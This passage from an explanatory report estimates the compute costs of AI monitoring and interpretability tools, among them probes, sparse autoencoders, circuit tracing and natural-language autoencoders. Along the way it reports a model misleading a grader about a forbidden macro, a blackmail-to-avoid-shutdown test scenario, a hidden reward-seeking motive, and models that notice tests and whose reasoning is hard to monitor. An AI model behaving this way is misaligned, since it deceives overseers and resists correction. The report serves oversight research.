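A developer can get more evidence without changing the agent by asking it follow-up questions after it finishes, such as whether it did anything suspicious, while its earlier reasoning is still in context. In preliminary tests on four OpenAI reasoning models, this improved monitorability, especially when the agent had reasoned only briefly, and asking repeatedly helped further. Most of the benefit came from the reasoning the model wrote before it answered, since the answers alone were less revealing. The developer pays only for the cases it wants to investigate.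 At Sonnet 5's prices, rereading a cached transcript of a million tokens costs 20 cents per question, plus the cost of the reasoning and the answer.

All of these methods work less well if a model's reasoning reveals less about its behaviour. In the 2025 study, two frontier reinforcement learning runs caused no significant loss of monitorability, though OpenAI warned that larger runs might. In 2026, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than the company's earlier models and had more control over what its chain of thought revealed. OpenAI said that similar declines in future models would probably soon make it much less confident that its current systems could detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

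When monitorability falls, each detected case costs more even if the monitoring overhead stays the same. If recall dropped from 80% to 60%, for example, each detected case would cost a third more, and the monitor would miss twice as many cases. A developer could spend more on the monitor to compensate, but a monitor can't recover reasoning the model never wrote down. OpenAI is studying whether it can reverse the change in future training, and whether monitors that read activations could replace some of the information the chain of thought no longer shows.

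## What does it cost to build interpretability tools for a large model?

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder learns without labels, so it can find features nobody thought to look for, but it takes far more computing power to train.

### How a sparse autoencoder learns

The developer runs the model on ordinary text and collects one layer's activations, x, for each token. The autoencoder that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) describe in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, a paper from OpenAI, then computes

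z = TopK(E(x − b))

x̂ = Dz + b

The encoder, E, is a grid of learned numbers with one row for each feature, and b is a list of learned constants. Multiplying E by x − b gives every feature a score. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero, so with k = 32 the autoencoder represents each token with 32 features from a dictionary of perhaps millions. The decoder, D, contains a list of numbers for each feature, and each list is as long as x. Multiplying each active feature's list by its score and adding the results gives x̂, the reconstruction of x.

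Training adjusts E, D and b to minimize the squared difference between x and x̂. Because so few features can be active at once, the reconstruction is most accurate when they capture patterns that recur in text. The developer doesn't specify what the features should mean. In GPT-4, Gao and colleagues found features for technical concepts such as algebraic rings, and others that respond to the same concept in several languages.

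Some features stop activating, or "die", during training, and computing their scores is then wasted work. Anthropic trained a dictionary of 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, and only 12 million remained active at the end. In OpenAI's tests, up to 90% of features died without preventive measures. Its researchers reduced this to 7% in their largest autoencoder with two changes. They started each feature's encoder weights in the same direction as its decoder weights, and they separately trained dead features to reconstruct what the live ones had missed. The second change added about 10% to the computation, which is a small increase if it keeps most of the dictionary active.

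### The bill for one layer

OpenAI trained its largest autoencoder, which had 16 million features, on GPT-4's activations for 40 billion tokens, taken from a layer five-sixths of the way through the model. GPT-4's dimensions are secret, but the example model shows what a similar project would involve.

The developer has to run the model on all 40 billion tokens, but only up to the layer in question. For each token, that takes five-sixths of a forward pass, or 3.4 × 10¹¹ operations.

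Each token's activations take up 32,768 bytes (16,384 numbers at two bytes each), so 40 billion tokens fill about 1,300 terabytes. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte a month, storing them would cost $26,000 a month. The disks also have to be fast, because reading everything once at 500 megabytes a second takes a month.

E and D each contain 16 million × 16,384 numbers, so the dictionary has about 524 billion parameters, more than twice the example model's 206 billion. Gao and colleagues had to split their autoencoder into 512 parts to spread it over enough chips.

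A straightforward training program does about six large multiplications per token to run the forward calculation and adjust the parameters. Since nearly all the scores in z are zero, Gao and colleagues wrote software that skips the zeros in every step except the first, where the encoder scores all the features to find the highest. This can reduce the computation nearly sixfold. In the example model, that first step takes 5.2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, about 1.3 times as many as the model's full forward pass.

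The table compares these compute requirements with the compute used to train the example model, assuming 10 trillion training tokens and three times the compute of a forward pass for each token. The second column is for a separate dictionary of the same size for every layer, which a researcher would need in order to follow a computation through the whole model.

| | One layer | All 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
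| Running the model | 0.11% of training compute | 0.13% |
| Training the dictionaries | 0.17% of training compute | 10.9% |
| Stored activations | 1.3 petabytes | 84 petabytes |
| Dictionary parameters | 524 billion | 34 trillion |

One run of the model produces the activations for every layer, so the compute for that step barely changes, while everything else grows 64-fold. A single layer would take about 46,000 hours of TPU v4 time at the speed estimated earlier, compared with about 19 hours for a probe. That is a lot for a monitoring tool but a small fraction of the compute used to train the model.

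These estimates also assume that the first attempt succeeds. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, a 2026 paper about a close relative of the sparse autoencoder, gives an unusually complete account of the computing used in a small academic project. It reports that most single-layer training runs took about three hours on one Nvidia H200 chip, but that the runs and searches for good settings on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model, took about 300 hours in total. Evaluating the results and tracing circuits took about another 230 hours across the project.

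### What a larger dictionary buys

Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders of many sizes to see how the reconstruction error falls as the number of features, n, rises. They measured the error relative to always guessing the average activations, so an error of 1 means that the dictionary has learned nothing useful. With 32 active features, the formula they fitted to GPT-4 simplifies to

error ≈ 0.20 + 1.49 ÷ n^0.163

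This gives an error of about 0.36 for a dictionary of a million features, 0.30 for 16 million and 0.25 for a billion. The error never falls below 0.20, however large the dictionary. The researchers suggest that part of the activations may be noise, or may have a structure that this kind of dictionary can't represent. Allowing more active features lowers the error but makes each token's description longer.

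The computation rises much faster than the error falls. A dictionary with more features takes more operations per token and needs more tokens before it stops improving. For GPT-4, the number of tokens grew roughly in proportion to n^0.65, where n is the number of features, so total computation grows roughly as n^1.65. By this trend, going from one million features to 16 million multiplies the computation by almost 100, and going from 16 million to a billion multiplies it by over 900 more.

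A dictionary of a billion features may not be excessive. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2024) reports that Anthropic estimated Claude 3 Sonnet probably contained orders of magnitude more features than Anthropic's 34-million-feature dictionary had found. On the example model, a billion-feature dictionary for a single layer would need about 590 billion tokens and 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations, which is over one and a half times the compute used to train the model.

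This estimate extrapolates a long way, and it seems too low for two reasons. It starts from OpenAI's 16-million-feature run, which the researchers stopped before it had finished improving because they didn't have enough compute. They also point out that the n^0.65 trend can't continue forever, since there would eventually be too few training examples per feature. A complete dictionary of a frontier model's features therefore seems out of reach with this method, although more efficient designs could change that.

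### What an incomplete dictionary leaves out

Gao and colleagues tested how much of GPT-4's computation their largest dictionary captured by replacing the real activations at one layer with the dictionary's reconstructions. With this change, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its pretraining compute. By a measure common in earlier work, the same dictionary recovered 98.2% of the model's performance. That measure compares using the dictionary with setting all of the layer's activations to zero, which damages predictions so badly that even a poor dictionary scores well.

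The 10% figure matters more for monitoring. A reviewer who relied on this dictionary would miss whatever made up the difference, which could include signs of misbehaviour. Many of the features in GPT-4 also activated for several unrelated things, so a reviewer who saw one activate couldn't always tell why.

The length of the training texts may matter especially for agents. OpenAI trained its dictionaries on excerpts of only 64 tokens, which the researchers thought might be too short to capture GPT-4's most interesting behaviour. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries on texts of up to 1,024 tokens and then tested them on longer documents. Reconstruction error was 12% higher in the last part of an 8,192-token document than on the training data. That increase is modest, but an agent's transcript can be a hundred times longer than that document.

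### One deep dictionary or many shallow ones

In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each trained very large dictionaries for a single layer of a frontier model. Other developers have trained smaller dictionaries for every layer of smaller models and released them publicly. The table shows the main projects.

| Developer and year | Models | Layers | Features per dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | Middle layer | 1 to 34 million |
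| OpenAI, 2024 | GPT-4 | One late layer | 128,000 to 16 million |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Gemma 2, 2 and 9 billion parameters | All | 16,000 to 1 million |
| Fudan University and partners, 2024 | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | All | 32,000 and 128,000 |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Gemma 3, 270 million to 27 billion | All | 16,000 to 1 million |
| Qwen Team, 2026 | Seven Qwen models, 1.7 to 35 billion | All | 32,000 to 128,000 |

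Covering every layer takes a lot of compute and storage, even with small dictionaries. Google DeepMind (2024) said that its first collection, Gemma Scope, took about 15% as much compute as training Gemma 2 9B, excluding the compute used to generate some of the model's training labels. The researchers also saved about 20 pebibytes (22.5 petabytes) of activations. For the example model, that much storage would hold activations on 40 billion tokens for only 17 of the 64 layers.

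Google limited the cost of training Gemma Scope's dictionaries partly by limiting the number of training tokens. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) lists 4 billion tokens for the dictionaries with about 16,000 features and 16 billion for those with a million. The largest dictionaries got four times as many tokens as the smallest, but under the trend OpenAI measured on GPT-2, they would have needed about twelve times as many. The two projects used different models and methods, so this is only a rough sign that Google's largest dictionaries could have improved with more tokens.

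*Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes the Qwen Team's collection of 544 dictionaries, counting one per layer at each combination of size and sparsity. Those for Qwen3.5-27B have about 82,000 features each, far fewer than OpenAI's 16 million. But one set covering all 64 layers has about 54 billion parameters, twice as many as the model.

The team's largest model is a mixture of experts with 35 billion parameters, but its activations are only 2,048 numbers wide, the same as those of Qwen's dense model with 1.7 billion. Storing one layer's activations therefore takes the same space for both. For a mixture-of-experts model, storage may cost much less than the total parameter count suggests. All the open models in the table are far smaller than Kimi K2.6, which has a trillion parameters.

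### Following a feature through the layers

Separate dictionaries make circuit analysis harder because a single feature can be spread over several layers, and each dictionary may find its own near-duplicate of it. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) also includes networks that cover several layers at once. One type, the cross-layer transcoder, learns to reproduce the output of the model's feedforward steps. Each of its features takes input from the activations at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. Researchers can use these features to draw simpler diagrams of how the model arrived at an answer.

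Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder has a separate list of numbers for every layer it can affect, so the number of parameters grows roughly with the square of the number of layers. For the example model, 64 separate transcoders with 16,384 features each would have about 34 billion parameters. A cross-layer transcoder with the same features would have about 575 billion, or 17 times as many. McDougall and colleagues used software that skips inactive features, which keeps the computation roughly proportional to the number of layers. This doesn't reduce the memory needed, so they had to split the parameters over many chips.

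The researchers saved time by building each multi-layer network from single-layer dictionaries they had already trained. Joining these dictionaries unchanged would have filled the network with duplicate features, so whenever the researchers picked a feature from an early layer, they excluded the most similar features in later ones. Even so, they trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. For the larger models, they trained a different kind of multi-layer network on just four layers.

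### Making activations as needed

He and colleagues avoided storing activations by producing them during training. In Llama 3.1 8B, one layer's activations take up 8,192 bytes per token, while the text itself takes 2 bytes. They estimated that saving the activations in advance would have required about 2 terabytes of storage and disks that read 500 megabytes a second. Without saving them, they could train a dictionary on a single Nvidia A100 chip.

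Their software runs the language model to fill a temporary store with activations, then trains the autoencoder on them in random order. When half have been used, the software runs the model again to refill the store and reshuffles everything. Shuffling matters because activations from the same document are similar, and the autoencoder learns less from a batch of similar activations.

Making activations as needed means running the model again for every new dictionary on the same layer. On the example model, each run takes 0.11% of the compute used to train the model, which is little for one dictionary. A developer who needed a hundred runs to find good settings would use 11%, and $26,000 a month for disks would be cheap by comparison. Making activations as needed therefore suits researchers with little storage and few dictionaries to train, while a laboratory that trains many on the same layer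 does better to save the activations, as Google and Anthropic both did.

### Using the same activations again

A developer can also save a small set of activations and train on it repeatedly. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, tested how small the set can be. They trained dictionaries of 16,000 to 128,000 features on Llama 3.1 8B for up to 1.28 billion tokens, with training data ranging from activations that were never repeated to a small set repeated 128 times.

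Quality rose quickly as the researchers added distinct activations, then levelled off. A dictionary with 16,000 features reached the plateau with 20 to 40 million activations, which cut storage by a factor of 32 to 64. Across their experiments, the researchers reported savings of 8 to 64 times with negligible loss of quality. They found the same pattern in other layers, in three Qwen models, and on mathematical text and computer code. The saving also applies to the computation needed to run the model, which has to produce each activation only once.

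Reusing activations saves much less storage for larger dictionaries. At the largest training budget, doubling the number of features roughly doubled the number of different activations needed, and reuse cut storage only 4 to 8 times for the dictionary with 128,000 features. If that pattern held up to 16 million features, the dictionary would need 20 to 39 billion different activations. OpenAI used 40 billion in total, so reuse would have cut its storage by half at best. This is a 120-fold extrapolation, but it suggests that reuse helps least with the dictionaries that need the most storage.

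Reuse may also hurt rare features more than the averages show. If a feature has a probability p of appearing in any one activation, the chance that it is missing from a set of U activations is

(1 − p)^U

A feature that appears once in 10 million tokens has about a 14% chance of being missing from a set of 20 million, and training on the same set repeatedly can't recover it. If it is present, it will probably appear only a few times. These numbers are approximate because the formula treats activations as independent, which they aren't. The researchers chose the size of the set by how well the dictionary reconstructs typical activations, and losing a few rare features would hardly change that. Someone building a dictionary to look for signs of weapons work or sabotage would care about those rare features, and should probably store more activations than the plateau in reconstruction quality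 suggests.

### Splitting the dictionary

Even with software that skips zeros, the encoder must compare every token with every feature. Mudide and colleagues reduced this work by splitting the dictionary into smaller dictionaries and adding a router, a tiny network that picks one dictionary for each token. With 64 small dictionaries, the encoder compares each token with only a sixty-fourth of the features.

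In tests on GPT-2 small, splitting the dictionary often gave the same reconstruction error for about a tenth of the computation. For a given number of features, though, the split dictionary did worse than an ordinary one. The researchers think this is because some features are useful to several of the small dictionaries, and each has to learn its own copy. Copies made up about 5% to 10% of the features. They also make monitoring harder, because a reviewer who watches one copy of a feature will miss the others.

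GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, with activations only 768 numbers wide. The method also worked well on one layer of Gemma 2 2B. If a tenfold saving carried over to the example model, training 16-million-feature dictionaries for all 64 layers would take about 1.2% of the model's training compute instead of 11%. For a single layer, the total compute would only halve, because running the model would then account for most of it.

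### When the model changes

A developer who updates a model doesn't always have to train new dictionaries from scratch. Zhengfu He and colleagues trained dictionaries on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has learned only to predict text, and tested them on the version that Meta had trained to follow instructions. The dictionaries still worked well at every layer except the last. McDougall and colleagues took dictionaries trained on a base model and trained them a little further on chat conversations, which took less time than training new ones. Neither method helps with a completely new model, for which the developer has to pay the full cost of training new dictionaries.

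### Labelling the features

The features in a finished dictionary are numbered but not named. To label one, a developer collects passages in which the feature is most active and asks a language model to describe what they have in common. Zhengfu He and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the 20 strongest examples for each feature and had it rate how consistent the pattern was, from 1 to 5. They did this for 768 of the roughly 21 million features in their collection. In a manual check, they found that about 10% of features had no pattern they could interpret.

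Labelling every feature in one dictionary is affordable. If the labelling model reads 20 passages of 100 tokens and writes a 50-token description for each feature, labelling costs 0.45 cents per feature at Anthropic's prices for Sonnet 5, or $72,000 for 16 million features. Labelling dictionaries of that size for all 64 layers would cost $4.6 million, and labelling a billion-feature dictionary for one layer would cost about the same.

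Collecting the passages also takes compute. Finding 20 examples of a feature that is active once in 10 million tokens takes about 200 million tokens of text. Running the example model and its dictionary on that much text takes about 230 chip-hours, but one pass collects examples for every feature, so this adds little to the total.

Checking the labels can cost much more than writing them. McDougall and colleagues gave a language model a feature's description and a shuffled list of passages, and asked it which passages would activate the feature. For 16 million features, checking this way with another 20 passages per feature would roughly double the bill to $144,000. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports 50,000 to 80,000 calls to Claude for a single evaluation, which is manageable for a research paper but would cover only a small fraction of a large dictionary.

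A short check can also miss a common mistake, which is a label that is too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "the word stop" fits all the examples, but it also predicts activity in many places where the feature is inactive. To catch this, a developer has to test the label on a lot of text where the feature is inactive. Gao and colleagues found that using GPT-4 for this was extremely expensive, so they used a much cheaper program that describes each feature as a set of short word patterns. It works for simple features but can't describe the abstract ones that a safety team would most want to check, such as deception.

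Developers can avoid most of the labelling by searching for features they already have a use for. The Qwen Team compares a set of examples that show some property, such as toxic language, with a set that doesn't, and examines only the features whose average activity differs most. That takes a few thousand runs of the model at most, instead of millions of descriptions. But the developer needs labelled examples, as they would for a probe, which costs a tiny fraction as much to train.

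## Can interpretability tools run on live traffic?

A finished dictionary also takes computing power every time a developer uses it. To score the features, the encoder does 2 × width × features operations per token. The model's own forward pass takes 2N, or 2 × 12 × layers × width², so the overhead for one layer is

overhead ≈ features ÷ (12 × layers × width)

For the example model, 12 × layers × width is about 12.6 million. Dictionary sizes are usually powers of two, so "a million" features means 1,048,576 and "16 million" means 16,777,216. Encoding one layer adds 8% to the forward pass with the smaller dictionary and 133% with the larger one. Million-feature dictionaries for all 64 layers would add 533%. Software that skips zeros doesn't lower these figures, since the encoder still scores every feature.

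At two bytes per number, the larger encoder also needs 550 gigabytes of memory, more than the model's own 412, and the smaller one needs 34. A dictionary with 16,384 features, about the size of the smallest in Google's collections, adds only 0.13% per layer, or 8% for all 64 layers, but it leaves out most of the rare features that a safety team might want.

### Computing only some of the features

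A developer who knows which features matter can skip computing the rest. Scoring one feature means multiplying the activations by one row of the encoder, which takes the same compute as running one linear probe. Scoring a thousand selected features adds 0.008% more compute.

Checking a single feature is harder with a TopK dictionary, because determining which features are active requires all the scores. Other designs give each feature its own fixed threshold, so each feature can be checked alone. A developer using a TopK dictionary could approximate this by choosing a cut-off based on earlier text.

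Selecting features in advance gives up the dictionary's main advantage, its ability to reveal things nobody thought to look for. Encoding every feature keeps that advantage, and the results are compact enough to store. With 32 active features per token, and six bytes for each feature's number and score, a token takes 192 bytes instead of the 32,768 for one layer's raw activations. The hypothetical service, with ten million conversations of 2,000 tokens a day, would store under 4 terabytes a day instead of 655. If staff later learned that a certain feature accompanies sabotage, they could search old traffic for it. Running the million-feature encoder would cost about $6,700 a day, equal to 8.3% of the $80,000 that the conversations cost.

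The developer can also use the full dictionary only on suspicious cases. If a probe flags 1% of traffic, the server can rerun the model on that traffic through the first five-sixths of its layers, then apply the 16-million-feature encoder. This takes about as much computation as 2.2 forward passes for each flagged token, which adds about 2.2% to the computation for all traffic. A person or another program still has to interpret the output, which for a 2,000-token conversation is a list of 64,000 active features.

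### Do features detect harm better than a plain probe?

A monitor that uses a few selected features takes almost as little compute to run as a plain probe, so the choice between them depends mainly on accuracy. There was good reason to expect features to do better, because a probe can pick up any pattern that separates harmful from harmless training examples, including accidental ones. A detector limited to a few meaningful features might rely on the right concept and keep working on unfamiliar text.

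In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published results from detectors they had trained to find harmful intent in users' prompts. On prompts from outside the training distribution, the detectors based on sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes. The team concluded that linear probes worked very well and needed little compute. Partly because of this result, it gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

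Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, under conditions that make probing hard, such as scarce or mislabelled training data. In every condition, probes on dictionary features did worse on average across datasets than logistic regression on the raw activations. The feature probes did win on some individual datasets, but adding them to a set of other methods brought no consistent gain over combining the other methods alone. Dictionaries also seemed promising for finding accidental patterns and poor-quality data, but simple methods gave similar results.

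Part of the explanation may be algebraic. Suppose a monitor adds up several feature scores, e₁ · x, e₂ · x and so on, with weights c₁, c₂ and so on. Without thresholds, the total equals

(c₁e₁ + c₂e₂ + …) · x

which is just a linear probe whose weights have to be a mixture of the selected encoder rows. An ordinary probe can use any weights, including these. The dictionary can help only if its thresholds or its restricted choice of weights prevent mistakes, and in these tests they usually didn't. A more accurate dictionary might not solve the problem. A follow-up post by the researchers, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, warns that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to how useful a dictionary is for other tasks.

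In these experiments, the researchers could already label what they were trying to detect. The case for dictionaries is stronger when an investigator doesn't know what is wrong with a model, but the evidence is mixed. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work at Anthropic in which an AI agent investigated a deliberately misaligned model. The agent could find the model's hidden motive when it had a dictionary trained on the same data as the model, but failed when the dictionary's training data left out the documents describing the motive. In the paper's own version of the test, a dictionary trained only on generic text didn't reliably help. It had features for individual symptoms, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the motive behind them.

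So the favourable result depended on the dictionary being trained on the incriminating data. A developer investigating its own model may have that data, but an investigator who could search it directly would often have less need for the dictionary. The plain probe is the better default for monitoring live traffic for known harms because it needs far less training compute and has usually been more accurate.

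### Testing what causes an output

A feature can be active during a harmful answer without helping to cause it. Researchers test for causes with activation patching. They run the model on two similar prompts, such as a request it refuses and one it answers, and save the activations from both. They then rerun the first prompt, replacing one component's activations with those from the second. If the model now answers instead of refusing, that component probably matters to the refusal.

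Testing each component takes another forward pass. The example model has 128 attention and feedforward steps, so testing them all on a 2,000-token prompt takes 128 passes, or about nine minutes on one TPU v4 chip at the speed estimated earlier. Testing each step separately at each token, to find where it matters, means 256,000 combinations and takes about 280 chip-hours. Reusing the computation that a replacement doesn't affect would reduce this, but it would still be a lot of computation for one prompt.

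Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once. It takes two forward passes, one for each prompt, and one backward pass, in which the computer works back from the output to find how much a small change in each activation would alter it. These rates of change are called gradients. For each component, the estimate is

effect ≈ gradient · (replacement activations − original activations)

The backward pass takes about as much compute as a forward pass, because the researcher needs gradients for activations but not for parameters. The whole calculation therefore takes about 12 seconds of chip time, however many components the researcher compares.

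Attribution patching needs fewer passes because it assumes that a large change has proportionally the same effect as a tiny one. This assumption can be badly wrong. If the model is almost certain to refuse, a tiny change in one component may barely affect the probability of refusal, while replacing the component completely might reverse the decision. Researchers can use attribution patching to find the most promising components and then check those with full patching. Checking 20 components brings the total to 23 passes, instead of hundreds of thousands.

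Neither method is practical for live monitoring. Besides the computation, every conversation would need a suitable comparison prompt, and the researcher would have to decide beforehand which aspect of the output to explain. Both methods are better suited to investigating conversations that another tool has flagged.

### Tracing a whole circuit

Patching can show that a component matters without showing what it does or which other components it works through. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe Anthropic's method for diagramming a model's intermediate steps in an attribution graph. They first train a cross-layer transcoder to stand in for the model's feedforward layers. They estimate that this training would take about 3,800 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s for a model with 9 billion parameters.

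For a given prompt, the researchers hold fixed which earlier tokens the attention step uses. They also add back the transcoder's errors, meaning whatever it failed to reproduce, so that the outputs match the original model's exactly. They can then calculate the direct effect of one feature on another with a simple multiplication, and each feature's input is the sum of the effects from earlier features, the prompt's tokens and the errors. They can follow a graph of these effects from the prompt to the answer. For example, when the model completed the acronym for "National Digital Analytics Group", the graph had separate paths for the letters D, A and G.

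Building the complete graph takes roughly one backward pass through the model for every active feature. Each token has on the order of a hundred active features, so a 50-token prompt needs about 5,000 passes, which would take up to eight minutes of chip time on the example model. A 2,000-token conversation is 40 times as long, so it has 40 times as many features, and each pass can cover 40 times as many tokens. The computation therefore grows 1,600-fold, and the complete graph could take 220 chip-hours.

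For longer prompts, Ameisen and colleagues can start at the output and trace only the most influential features, stopping once they have enough. Even so, the compute required limited their evaluation to 260 graphs, on a research model with only 18 layers.

Human time is usually the tighter limit. The software prunes the graph to about a tenth of its features, which the researchers say reduces the behaviour it explains by roughly 20%. The pruned graph can still have hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections. Anthropic reported in 2025 that understanding the circuits took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of tens of words. Its researchers found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. At three hours per attempt, each satisfactory explanation takes about 12 hours of work.

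At three hours per graph, reviewing the hypothetical service's 5,000 daily false flags would take 15,000 hours a day, the work of almost 1,900 people. Three hours is an optimistic estimate, because those conversations are far longer than the prompts Anthropic studied.

The graphs are also incomplete because the method holds attention fixed. They can trace what information moved from one token to another, but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues checked their graphs by switching off features and measuring the effect on later ones. Over 20 prompts, the measured effects had a correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graphs predicted. That is high enough for the graphs to suggest explanations, but an investigator would want to test important ones separately.

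### Turning activations into sentences

Anthropic's natural-language autoencoders remove much of the work of interpretation by translating activations into text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make two copies of the model under study. One, the verbalizer, takes a single token's activations from one layer and writes a description of them. The other, the reconstructor, uses only that description to estimate the original activations. The researchers first train both copies on summaries written by Claude, then use reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions.

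The descriptions need to be fairly long because they are the reconstructor's only input. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation. When the researchers cut the descriptions to two or three sentences, the reconstructions became substantially worse. The verbalizer also processes only one activation at a time, so covering a whole text requires a new description for every token.

Describing every token of a conversation would take about 500 times as much computation as the conversation itself on the example model. At Anthropic's prices for Sonnet 5, one description costs half a cent, so describing every token of a 2,000-token conversation would cost $10. A reviewer model could read the same conversation and write 500 tokens about it for less than a cent. The million-token agent job described earlier cost $22.70 to run, and describing every token of it would cost $5,000. Fraser-Taliente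 and colleagues consider describing every token impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens and infeasible for a production training run.

Sampling reduces the cost. To check whether a model suspected it was being tested, the researchers had the verbalizer describe 50 random tokens from the model's response, then used another model to look for signs of suspicion in the descriptions. This takes about 25,000 written tokens, or 25 cents, per transcript. Checking the hypothetical service's 5,000 false flags this way would cost $1,250 a day, much less than the $42,000 for staff to review them.

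A sample can miss something brief, though. If 5% of a response's tokens show signs of a problem, 50 random tokens have a 92% chance of including at least one of them. If only 1% do, the chance is 39%. In a test where Claude could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the descriptions showed suspicion of a test less often than Claude's written reasoning did, apparently because the sample missed the short passages where Claude mentioned the test. In a million-token transcript, 50 tokens would be one in 20,000. A probe could select which tokens to describe, but then the verbalizer would mostly describe problems that the probe can already detect.

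The descriptions did reveal evidence that was missing from the text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test of whether Claude Opus 4.6 would take destructive actions while coding. In 16% of cases, the descriptions showed signs that the model suspected it was being tested, although it never wrote this. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of coding problems, and below 1% on real Claude.ai conversations. A developer who relied only on the written reasoning would have been too confident that the model behaved the same way in tests and in use.

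Anthropic also used the tool to trace problems to their source. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The tool's descriptions mentioned the other language long before the model switched to it, so researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer. They searched the training data and found such examples. In the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, the tool helped explain why the model, after using a forbidden macro in a program, had added a variable stating that it had used none. The descriptions suggested that the variable was meant to mislead the task's grader.

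The most direct test of the tool's value was the search for a hidden motive mentioned earlier, in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to do whatever it believed would score well with a flawed reward model, the model that grades answers during training. An AI auditor without access to the training data identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with the natural-language autoencoder and in less than 3% without it, even when it had other interpretability tools. The improvement was large, but the auditor still failed most of the time. At 13% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts would be about 75%, though a developer would then have to recognise the correct report among the ten.

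The verbalizer also makes things up. Its descriptions sometimes include quotations or names that aren't in the original text, and this didn't become less common with training. Researchers can check such details against the text, but they can't check claims about the model's unwritten reasoning in the same way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trust general themes more than details, and trust claims more when they recur over several tokens. Checking for recurrence multiplies the number of descriptions needed, which adds to the compute required.

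The results also depend on the layer. Descriptions from just before the middle of the Haiku model revealed the hidden motive, while those from two-thirds of the way through mentioned only individual symptoms. An auditor who doesn't know the right layer may have to train and run the tool on several.

Developers can also train a verbalizer to answer a specific question about an activation, which could take far fewer tokens than a full description. But in Anthropic's tests, rewording the question shifted scores by as much as 10%, and the model sometimes invented a confident answer that fitted the question. Probes take even less compute for questions that a developer can specify in advance.

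### Matching the tool to the traffic

The table compares the computation each tool needs for a 2,000-token conversation on the example model, measured in forward passes over the whole conversation. The figures leave out training, human time and the extra chip time that writing takes.

| Tool | Forward passes' worth of computation | Most suitable use |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.00000008 | Every token |
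| 1,000 selected features | 0.00008 | Every token |
| Million-feature dictionary, one layer | 0.08 | Every token if the results are worth storing, otherwise samples |
| 16-million-feature dictionary, one layer | 1.3 | Samples and flagged cases |
| Attribution patching | 3 | Flagged cases and audits |
| Natural-language autoencoder, 50 tokens | 12.5 | Samples, flagged cases and audits |
| Activation patching, 128 components | 130 | Audits |
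| Natural-language autoencoder, every token | 500 | Short passages in audits |
| Circuit tracing, complete graph | Up to 200,000 | Short prompts in audits |

The systems that developers have described publicly mostly fit this pattern. Google's cyberattack detectors for Gemini, the first layer of OpenAI's internal monitoring and the first stage of Anthropic's cascade all use probes. None of these systems, as their developers describe them, runs a full dictionary on its traffic. A developer could afford to run a small one, but it would be worth running only if it caught something that probes miss, and the tests so far give little reason to expect that for known harms.

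The clearest example of running an interpretability tool on samples is Anthropic's use of natural-language autoencoders on 50 tokens from each transcript. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied this method to safety tests, internal coding sessions and conversations that users had agreed to share for training. Two of the 50 coding sessions showed signs that the model suspected a test, but both were conversations about designing tests. The researchers treated that 4% as a rough false alarm rate. It is acceptable for comparing one test with another, but it is 80 times the 0.05% rate at which the invented service already had more flags than its staff could easily review.

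Audits can use the most compute-intensive tools because they cover a few prompts instead of millions. Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic investigated why it sometimes ignored the results of software tools. In one case, researchers gave it a sum whose answer was 491 and rigged the calculator to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Descriptions from the natural-language autoencoder suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the calculator and then relied on its own result. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, the most compute-intensive tool, and found that features for numbers ending in 91 outweighed those for the calculator's answer. The autoencoder, which needs less compute, had narrowed the question enough that the graph had to explain only one short prompt.

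## Do monitoring costs grow faster or slower than the model?

Suppose the example model's developer builds a successor with twice the width (32,768) and twice as many layers (128). Because the parameter count scales with layers × width², the successor has eight times as many parameters, about 1.65 trillion, and does eight times as much computation per token. A monitoring tool's overhead falls if the tool's own computation grows less than eightfold, and rises if it grows more.

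When a model's layers become twice as wide and its parameters grow eightfold, the computation for a linear probe on one layer doubles, because the probe has one weight for each activation. Its overhead, as a share of the model's computation, falls to a quarter of what it was. A dictionary's encoder compares the activations with every feature, so its computation also doubles if the number of features stays the same. If the number of features also grows eightfold, the encoder's computation grows 16-fold and its overhead doubles.

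| Tool | Overhead on the example model | Overhead on the successor | Tool's own computation per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, one layer | 0.000008% | 0.000002% | 2 times as much |
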